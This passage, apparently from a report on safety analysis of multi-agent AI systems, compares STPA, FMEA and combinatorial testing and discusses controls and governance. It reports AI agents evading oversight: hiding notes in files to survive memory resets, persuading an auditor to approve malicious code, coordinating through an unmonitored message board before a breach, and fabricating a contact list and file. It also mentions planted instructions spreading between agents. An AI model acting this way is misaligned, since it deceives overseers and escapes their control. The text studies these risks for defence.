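Assessors base their estimates on tests, past events and expert judgement. If a test team gets past a filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about one step in a scenario. Evidence for later steps, such as how a disrupted payment system would affect the public, is usually weaker. The assessors first make separate estimates, then compare their reasons and adopt the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against complacency, but it makes the result a cautious figure rather than the average of their opinions.

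Many of these numbers are arguably guesses. If the estimate for each of four steps spans a tenfold range, their product spans a 10,000-fold range. Nobody can check an estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe against past cases, and a precise-looking risk level may persuade a manager who would have questioned the word "unlikely". Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective and that another team may not reproduce them exactly, but they argue that written estimates expose the assumptions behind a judgement so that other people can challenge them. People who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide whether to accept it, and their assumptions are harder to find.

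NASA's experience gives the reply some support. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes a calculation that gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Discouraged by the result, the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods instead of such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Abandoning the calculations did not make the missions any safer, though better estimates might not have saved the shuttle.

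The reply is most convincing when a conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. A company may not know whether each of its three safeguards misses 1 request in 50 or 1 in 200. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, that cause accounts for more than 99% of the joint failures in either case, and the company should look for it before improving any single safeguard. These estimates would be a poor basis for promising a regulator that leaks will stay below 1 in 1,000, because the estimated leak rate ranges from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500.

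## Finding harmful interactions before deployment

An analyst can estimate the risk of a harmful interaction only after somebody has thought of it. Developers can look for unnoticed interactions by reasoning through a system's design or by testing its components together. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed for reasoning through designs, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines give one another and asks when each would be dangerous, whether or not any component has failed.

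### The four steps of STPA

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an imagined AI company that uses a language-model agent for its own research. The agent can run experiments, browse the web and change the company's code, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so other models and a human auditor check its work. The setup comes from a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) that Korbak and colleagues sketched earlier that year.

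The analyst first decides which losses to prevent. Mylius lists six and focuses on one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. The analyst then lists the hazards that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Mylius lists 18 hazards and follows the one in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.

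In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Arrows in one direction show its commands, which STPA calls control actions, and arrows in the other show the feedback it receives. One controller in Mylius's diagram is the "blue team", the developers who maintain the safeguards, and one of its control actions is shutting down the agent.

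The third step is to ask four questions about every control action. For the shutdown, the answers are:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if the team does not give the command? | The agent keeps running while data leaks |
| What if the team does give it? | The agent stops although no data has leaked |
| What if the command comes at the wrong time? | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
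| What if it lasts for the wrong time? | The agent stays off long after the team has dealt with the leak |

The second and fourth answers would waste the company's research time but wouldn't leak anything. Listing them with the others is useful because a team trying to avoid one kind of mistake may make the opposite one.

Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe control action. In Mylius's scenario for the delayed shutdown, the team notices an attempted leak while the company is rushing to finish important research. The team lets the agent continue under closer monitoring, wrongly believing this will be enough. The security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown, managers underestimate the damage a leak would do, and the data gets out. All the software may have worked, and the team may have done what its managers expected.

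An analyst using either STPA or FMEA could have considered an early engine shutdown on the Mars Polar Lander. But the last step of STPA then requires the analyst to explain why the software might wrongly conclude that the lander was on the ground. The leg sensors' false signal is one possible explanation, even though no sensor had failed.

### What the analysis added to the safety case

Mylius developed scenarios for three more unsafe control actions. In one, a bug prevents the system from erasing the agent's memory between tasks. In another, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve malicious code. In the third, the agent hides notes in files it is allowed to change, so the information survives even when the memory reset works.

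The bug is an ordinary component failure, which FMEA would probably also reveal. The hidden notes better illustrate what STPA is for, since the agent is allowed to write to the files and the reset works as intended. OpenAI's agents later used a permitted service similarly to leave messages for one another before the Hugging Face breach. The decision to let their run continue in June 2026 also resembles the first answer in the shutdown table. These similarities suggest that STPA can direct attention to the right places, but they don't show that OpenAI would have acted on such a warning.

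According to Mylius, the analysis identified technical, human, organisational and operational factors that the safety case would have to address to provide more assurance. Mylius does not list item by item what the safety case lacked, and Korbak and colleagues had not intended their sketch to be exhaustive. No second analyst spent the same time looking for problems without STPA. The comparison therefore shows that STPA can extend a safety case, but not that it works better than other careful methods, and Mylius does not claim that it does.

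The demonstration covers one loss, one hazard and four unsafe control actions, and no AI company checked the diagram against a real system. The demonstration also leaves out the company's pre-deployment tests, although the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches of 2026 both occurred during tests. Mylius cites a trial at Google as evidence that the method is practical. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a real service, and Google judged, with hindsight, that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial is more useful evidence than the demonstration, which used an imagined company.

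### STPA and FMEA on the same system

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a system that generates images from text. They drew on interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and on workshops with 15 artists, then examined three stages of the system's development and use.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
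|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals are a coincidence. The analyses were deliberately incomplete, and a failure mode is not the same unit as an unsafe control action. The contents of the two lists are more informative. With both methods, the researchers found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. They found hazards between teams only with STPA. For example, the team responsible for ethical standards might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The product team might also set the image model's limits badly because it never sees the output filter's results.

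Some of this difference comes from what the researchers chose to include. Their FMEA tables had rows for filters, models and steps in the work, while their STPA diagrams had boxes for teams. An FMEA table with a row for "send the requirements to the product team" might have revealed the delay too. The same person led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas from one could easily have influenced another.

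Medical physicists have also compared FMEA and STPA for radiosurgery, which uses focused radiation to treat small targets such as tumours. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2016 study by Pawlicki and colleagues. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of which the team scored as high-risk. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them, with no ranking. Several scenarios can lead to the same unsafe control action, so the 472 scenarios should not be counted as separate hazards and compared with the 132 failure modes.

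Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, avoided this problem by counting the same thing for every method. They asked 21 students, in three groups of seven, to write software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

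| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |

The students listed 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23% longer. They had two hours for each task, so the STPA groups might have found more with extra time. STPA's advantage in the number of types of requirement was much smaller, and each method's average comes from only three joint lists.

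Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first percentage "recall", which usually means the share of correct answers found. But the three figures add up to exactly 100%, and the total would be higher if two groups had found the same requirement and both received credit for it. Either the groups' lists never overlapped, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figures are therefore better evidence of how much the students wrote with each method than of how much they missed.

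*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods' results for a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. The STPA results came from an earlier paper by Sulaman et al., *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, where the first step of the analysis identified 14 inadequate commands or events. A different researcher then carried out the FMEA without reviewing those results, and took about as long as the STPA had taken. The team concluded that the two methods gave "similar analysis results".

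This may be because the researchers used a modern form of FMEA that covers software and counts interface errors as possible causes. One row of their analysis describes a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which is an interaction between the car and its driver. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that people who helped develop STPA had produced the earlier comparisons that favoured it. In one of those comparisons, Fleming and colleagues found 19 safety requirements for an air-traffic procedure that were missing from the official analyses.

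The comparisons support using STPA to look for problems between teams and between people and machines, but they don't support a general claim that it finds far more hazards than FMEA. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes the two methods as complementary, which fits the evidence better than treating STPA as a replacement for FMEA.

### How much depends on the analyst

Two analysts can use STPA correctly and get different results. The review by Hindmarsh and colleagues lists two studies of the same radiotherapy machine, the Halcyon. One reported 144 unsafe control actions and 385 scenarios, and the other reported 110 and 254. The studies may have covered different parts of the treatment, but the analyst also chooses which parts to cover. FMEA has the same weakness, since the radiosurgery studies in the review each found between 99 and 409 failure modes.

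An analyst is also unlikely to ask about a connection that is missing from the diagram. Competing lenders who all adopt the same harmful product are especially hard to represent, because none of them gives the others commands. An analyst could add a regulator that controls them all, but would first have to recognise that the competition is a problem. STPA works much better for a double refund. The payment tool has a clear control action, and an analyst who asks when a payment would be unsafe is likely to think of an order that the shop has already refunded.

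STPA doesn't provide probabilities. A hospital with 472 scenarios can start with those that lead to the worst losses, but it can't use the method to determine which of two scenarios with the same outcome is more likely. Mylius replies that numerical methods can fail for events without precedent, so expert judgement may be the best guide available. But a company with a limited budget still has to decide which scenarios to address first.

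The fourth step, explaining why a controller would give an unsafe command, is also harder when the controller is a learned model. An analyst can explain a thermostat's command by the temperature it measured and the rule it follows. Developers of a language model have no comparable list of its beliefs and rules. Rismani and colleagues left the image model's internal structure out of their analysis because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure.

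*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension that adds control actions from the model's development and from finer functions within its machine-learning parts. In the researchers' own comparison, ordinary STPA revealed only some of the hazards they found with DeepSTPA, but the extension took longer and was more complicated. Even without it, an analyst can draw the model as a single box and consider what would happen if it misused each of its permissions. Mylius found the hidden-notes scenario this way. This method identifies harmful actions to guard against but doesn't explain what would lead the model to take them.

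### Testing combinations without testing them all

Tests can reveal interactions that an analyst never imagined, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If a tester can switch each component on or off, the system has more than a million possible versions.

Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number of tests needed. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, testers construct a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of settings for any group of parameters of a chosen size. The following array covers every pair among three optional parts of an agent with four tests, instead of the eight needed to cover every combination of all three.

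| Test | Memory | Email | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | On | Off |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | Off | On | On |

Any two columns contain all four possible settings: both off, both on, and each one on without the other. The saving grows quickly with the number of components. For 20 components, eight tests are enough:

1. Switch each component on in exactly four of the eight tests, always including the first. There are 35 ways to choose the other three, so every component can have a different set.
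2. Any two components are both on in the first test.
3. Their sets are different but the same size, so each component is on in at least one test where the other is off.
4. Their sets share the first test, so together they take up at most seven tests. Both components are therefore off in at least one of the eight.

Tests that cover every pair may not cover every larger group. The four tests in the table never switch on memory, email and web search together, so they would miss a harm that needs all three, like those Zhang and colleagues found with some sets of updates. A tester can build an array that covers every group of three, but it needs more tests.

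The case for testing only small combinations of conditions comes largely from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, who in 2004 examined fault reports from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions triggered most of the failures, and none needed more than six. This is good evidence that testing small combinations finds most of the faults that people report in ordinary software. It is weaker evidence about faults that need many conditions, because these are rare and hard to diagnose and may never be reported.

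Agents are harder to test this way, partly because their behavior varies between runs. If a combination causes harm in 5% of runs, a tester needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. The eight tests then require about 480 runs, which is still feasible for many products.

Open-ended inputs are a more serious problem. A covering array requires a list of factors and a limited number of values for each, such as "on" and "off" or three levels of blur in an image, but a message from another agent can contain any text. The tester could sort messages by length or topic, but few testers would think to include a mild phrase like the one that raised denials in the credit experiment by Bajaj and colleagues. Most agent failures might still depend on only two or three factors, as in Kuhn's data, but a tester would need to know which ones.

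*TestifAI* identifies another limit in earlier work on image recognition and similar systems. Researchers have used these arrays to create varied tests, but not to predict how a model will respond to untested combinations. Passing the tests is therefore direct evidence only about the combinations they include.

### What tests of several agents can measure

A typical test of a single model gives it a prompt and scores the answer. Testers of a multi-agent system can also check which agents took part, which tools they used and whether one agent passed work to another. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes measuring how much of this structure a set of tests covers. The tester draws the agents and tools as points, with lines for permitted tool connections, restricted tool connections and handovers between agents. Four scores then give the share of reachable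 agents, and of each kind of line, that appeared in the tests.

A system can produce the right final result in every test even if some interactions between its agents were never tested. Suppose a coordinating agent should pass medical questions to a specialist, but during testing it answers them all correctly by itself. Every test passes, but the developers learn nothing about the handover. They may first see it after deployment, when a patient asks a harder question.

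Testing every connection once can still miss harmful interactions. In the double refund, one valid request would count as covering the connection between the filter and the payment tool, but the harm appears only when the customer asks again. The scores also depend on which connections developers have declared. The message board that OpenAI's agents created would not have been on the diagram, so testers could have achieved a perfect score without finding it.

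Existing tests often fall well short of even this standard. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the points in an agent's surrounding software where the next action depends on the model. Of 98 conditions that control how work moves through the system, the existing tests fully covered only 14. They never reached 62, and they tried only some of the possible outcomes of the other 22. Conditions that depend on the agent's accumulated context also had low coverage, with about 22% fully tested. These are hard to reach because testers have to recreate a situation that may have developed over many steps.

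Replacing the model can also change how the parts interact. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that an agent tested with one model may fail badly with another that calls tools differently. One of its five measures of coverage is therefore the share of supported models tested. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, (*C*₁ × *C*₂ × *C*₃ × *C*₄ × *C*₅)^(1/5), which is zero if any of them is zero. But a team that tests one of four supported models and scores 100% on every other measure still gets about 76%, so it should report the separate scores as well.

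A team can also miss interactions if it measures test coverage of models and tools separately. With four models and ten tools, it could use every model and every tool in ten tests but try only ten of the 40 model-tool pairs. If one model misreads the results of one tool, the team could easily miss the problem despite full coverage on both measures.

These coverage scores don't measure harm. To find out whether an interaction is dangerous, testers have to compare how the agents behave alone and together, as Zhang and colleagues did with updates, or change the order in which they act, as Bajaj and colleagues did with loan reviewers. STPA can help testers choose which comparisons to make. If an agent might hide notes in files, for example, they could give it information in one task, reset its memory, and see whether it can use the information in the next. They could then repeat the test, restoring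 the files to their original state as well. If the agent remembers only when its files survive the reset, the testers can show the developers that it uses the files to carry information between tasks.

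## Choosing controls and who can apply them

A developer who has found a dangerous interaction can repair one of the parts or change how the parts affect one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where both were possible. In the AI Village, a public experiment, AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Asked to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

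The Village's operators eventually banned o3 after it spread false information for months. Reid and colleagues suggest changing how the agents interact instead, by recording who created each file and on what evidence. Such a record would help against false files from any agent, not just o3. But the agents would have to read and believe it, and nobody has rerun the event to see whether they would. Using models from different companies is a weaker remedy, since these agents already came from different companies.

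Repairing a part makes sense when that part keeps failing in the same way. Changing how the parts interact is more useful when any of several parts could start the same chain of events, or when every part already works.

### Quotas and separate permissions

A quota stops one part of a system from using up what the others need. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 calls a day to a paid service. Each has a reason to make any call that helps with its own task, so three busy agents could use them all by noon and leave none for the other seven. A quota of 100 calls each prevents this, but if only two agents have work that day, 800 calls go unused.

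Simulations suggest the problem is real for language models. In the GovSim benchmark, groups of models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, they usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. The evidence for quotas comes mainly from human communities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can preserve shared resources under certain conditions, including monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with each violation. Reid and colleagues add that voluntary restraint is unlikely to last among competitors, because a company that limits its own agents leaves more of the resource for its competitors' agents.

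A quota also requires a safe way to handle the requests it excludes. In the earlier driverless taxi example, staff could answer 40 requests a minute and the cars sent 60. A limit of 40 would end the queue but leave 20 cars a minute without an answer. If those cars crossed the junction anyway, traffic would keep moving, but without the check that the requests were meant to provide.

Separating capabilities prevents harms that need two permissions at once, such as the leak of hospital records used to illustrate Spera's theorem. The agent that writes emails could work with placeholders such as "patient 17" and never see the real data. Ordinary software would fill in the details after checking that the recipient is allowed to see them. Banks have long divided duties similarly, so that nobody can both request and approve a large payment.

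Reid and colleagues cite a study in which language models leaked private information in roughly 40% of multi-party meeting summaries, even when explicitly told to protect it. The study is good evidence against relying on a model's discretion, but it doesn't measure how well separation works.

Separating permissions between agents can fail if an agent without a permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Language models are especially prone to it because developers seldom train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The software therefore has to check that the person who started the task has the authority for each sensitive action.

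Dividing the work also creates handovers, where information can get lost. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without naming the departure airport. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A form with required fields would have made the booking agent request the missing details. But a form can't prevent every misunderstanding, because two companies may fill in the same "deadline" field and mean different things by it.

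### Delays, halts and staged release

Delays loosen coupling by giving people time to step in. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Checking again before the purchase would have prevented the mistake, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel, though the seller would have had to hold the goods without knowing whether the sale would stand. Delays also help little once private data has reached an outsider, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

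Reid and colleagues also recommend delays to calm markets where many agents react to the same signal. Whether a delay helps depends on its design. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents notice that one insurer has become cheaper. If each waits 24 hours and then acts on the old price, they all still switch at once, a day later. A fixed delay helps only if the insurer changes its price during the wait and the agents check it again. Giving each agent a random delay of one to ten days would spread the switching out to about 100 customers a day, even if the insurer's price stayed the same.

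Automatic halts interrupt a chain reaction. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading after a sharp fall. In the 2010 Flash Crash, to which automated trading contributed, American shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Reid and colleagues propose similar halts for AI agents, starting with a slowdown and ending with a complete pause. They would keep the trigger levels secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them. A market's operator can enforce a halt, as stock exchanges do, but Reid and colleagues report no test of one among AI agents.

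AI companies have begun to build ways to halt their own systems. OpenAI has a "control room" that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a command. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own. Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping the models. When a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Halts can also delay a company's work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

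Before adding a halt, engineers have to check that the system is safe when it stops. Driverless taxis that stop in the road can cause the congestion the halt was meant to prevent. Stopping a coordinating agent may also leave the agents it launched running. Engineers can prevent this by passing the stop command to every agent or giving each agent a time limit after which it shuts down.

Staged release exposes harms that grow with the number of agents, customers or permissions. The developer starts with a few agents in a closed environment and adds more as the results come in. This takes time, and a successful stage can be misleading if the harm only appears above a threshold. For example, if each taxi sends one request every ten minutes during a power cut, staff who can answer 40 a minute can support 400 taxis. Trials with 100, 200 and 300 taxis would all go smoothly. To predict the problem,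 the company would have to measure the requests per taxi during a real or simulated power cut in at least one trial, then calculate how many taxis would send more than 40 a minute in total.

Shah and colleagues recommend staged deployment as a remedy for AI mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release. The evidence that stages catch harmful interactions is mixed. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users and still went on to release it.

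### Who can apply a control

These controls work only if somebody has the power to apply them. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, writing for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguish three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace. In open environments, nobody governs the whole system.

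To see how the tiers differ, consider a malicious message that tells any agent reading it to send a customer file to an outside address and pass the message on. Such messages already exist. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions, but that figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

| Tier | What the company can do itself | What it needs from others |
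|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Restrict permissions, filter messages, stop all the agents and restore their files | Little, apart from help from the supplier of its model |
| Federated governance | Do the same for its own agents | Shared channels that someone monitors, labels showing where each message came from, and joint tests |
| Open environments | Treat every message and tool as hostile, limit what its agents can do, or stay out | Tool makers who sign their releases, and registries that withdraw infected tools |

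When the message comes from a company's own files, the company can block it at every step, but it may not notice the message in time. OpenAI had authority over all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but its staff did not at first understand what the agents' message board meant.

When the message arrives from a supplier's agent, the company can protect its own agents but cannot inspect or stop the supplier's. The marketplace can, if its rules allow it. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Such flights are routine because everyone follows a shared international framework, but AI agents do not yet have one as mature.

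In an open environment, the message might be hidden in a popular tool that agents download from a public registry. It could reach dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. The registry can withdraw the tool, but a warning might not reach every agent that has already used it, and no single operator can halt the spread across all the platforms. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. Checking the tools may also become harder because agents increasingly write them. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of one kind of tool server in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

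A company can change tiers without realising it. If it builds a customer service agent for people and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company's agent is now dealing with an agent that the company does not govern. The company can reduce the danger by limiting its agent to simple tasks, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, but this makes the agent less useful.

Industry representatives told Reid and colleagues that organisations still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. The framework therefore addresses systems that are not yet common. It identifies who could apply each control, but not how well the control would work or whether that party would want to apply it.

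### Safety frameworks and the single model

The leading developers decide which safeguards a model needs by measuring what it can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ways of causing such harm, and it also needs safeguards during development.

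With this approach, a developer can test its own model before release, and one test covers a model that thousands of products may later use. The thresholds also give the developer a reason to act before anyone is harmed. But the developer may learn little from testing one model about what it can do alongside others. Suppose an attack has 12 steps, and a developer restricts any model that can complete at least 10. One model can do steps 1 to 7 and another can do steps 6 to 12. Each can complete only seven, so neither is restricted, but together they can carry out the whole attack.

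OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* acknowledges that, in the areas it tracks, the company had relied on its models' "own limitations" for confidence that they were safe to deploy. This argument is sensible for a model working alone, but much weaker when another agent can make up for the model's limitations.

The wording of a threshold can cause a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that assigns an AI to its critical level if the AI would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Read literally, this excludes cases where either of two models would be enough, because neither is unique. The but-for test has the same gap when there are two sufficient causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that developers often don't specify whether a threshold applies to a model's raw capability or to the model in a particular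 environment. This distinction matters because the same model may be far more dangerous with an expert user.

OpenAI also prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria help the company focus on disasters it couldn't correct afterwards. But they make the company unlikely to track slow harms such as the competing lenders' rejections, however many people those harms affect. The framework's areas for further research include autonomous replication and models that undermine safeguards, but not harmful interactions between agents.

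In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and more research into how models reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. These changes could catch some dangerous interactions, but they mostly extend the existing approach.

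OpenAI's November post goes further by describing tests of whether agents that should be isolated can communicate. These tests directly address a harmful interaction, but only between agents that OpenAI runs itself. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers interactions more clearly, listing "multi-agent stability" as one of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

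### What one developer can do about structural risks

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of DeepMind's safety approach because each such risk often needs its own remedy, and because many of those remedies require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. Research on single models can still help. For example, lawmakers might forbid pricing agents to collude, but "collude" is hard to define precisely. If developers learn to train models to follow such vague rules reliably, lawmakers will have more options.

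Pricing software is an example of a problem that a developer might be unable to solve alone. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after they adopted pricing algorithms. The programs had no explicit way to communicate. The stations benefited at their customers' expense, so a developer that sold software designed to keep prices low might lose business to its rivals. A regulator or marketplace would have to set a rule for everyone.

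A developer has more power when many agents use its model. If four funds use the same model and all sell on the same day, changing that model could make their decisions differ and prevent a crash. DeepMind's argument is convincing when competing companies have different models, but less so when one model is common throughout the market.

### Whether safeguards add new dangers

Perrow's work suggests caution about almost any new safeguard, because each one adds connections where unexpected interactions can occur. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a monitor connected to all of them adds ten more. Most of the new connections will be harmless, but any of them could cause a problem like the backlog that Waymo's confirmation requests created. Safeguards can also fail together, which reduces the benefit of adding more.

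The objection applies less to taking a permission away from an agent, which removes an interaction, than to adding a monitor, which creates one. Reid and colleagues warn that agents trained to avoid a monitor's alerts may learn to hide what they are doing. Frequent alerts can also tire human reviewers until they approve almost everything. A company can check for this by secretly adding known errors to the material they review and counting how many they catch.

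Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which all did dangerous work under time pressure and avoided catastrophes. Roberts proposed identifying such high-reliability organisations by how many times they could have failed catastrophically but didn't. Later researchers attributed their success to habits such as treating small anomalies as signs of a wider problem and letting the person with the most expertise make decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank.

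Counting opportunities for failure is a better way to judge a safety record than counting years. A plant with a 1% chance of disaster each year has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one, so a clean 20-year record is weak evidence of safety. If an organisation completes 30,000 risky operations without a catastrophe, an analyst can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per operation, as long as the operations are similar and independent. Such a record supports the claim that dangerous work can be done safely, but it doesn't show that particular habits made it safe. To show that, researchers would also have to check whether organisations with poor records have the same habits.

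Critics, including Dulac, Marais and Leveson, question whether these organisations were as complex and tightly coupled as their admirers claimed. Air traffic controllers deliberately keep coupling loose, and a carrier's crew can send an approaching aircraft round to try landing again. If the critics are right, the safety records don't refute Perrow, because he expected inevitable accidents only where complexity and tight coupling occur together. They would support designing systems with more time and space for correction, which is also the purpose of delays and reversible actions in AI products.

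AI companies could adopt some of the same habits, such as investigating strange behaviour before it causes harm. But an aircraft carrier's crew repeats similar operations thousands of times under one chain of command, while AI products change often and their agents may deal with strangers. Near misses are also hard to learn from when companies keep them private. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain incidents that became known after deployment and rarely include the smaller failures that companies discover internally.
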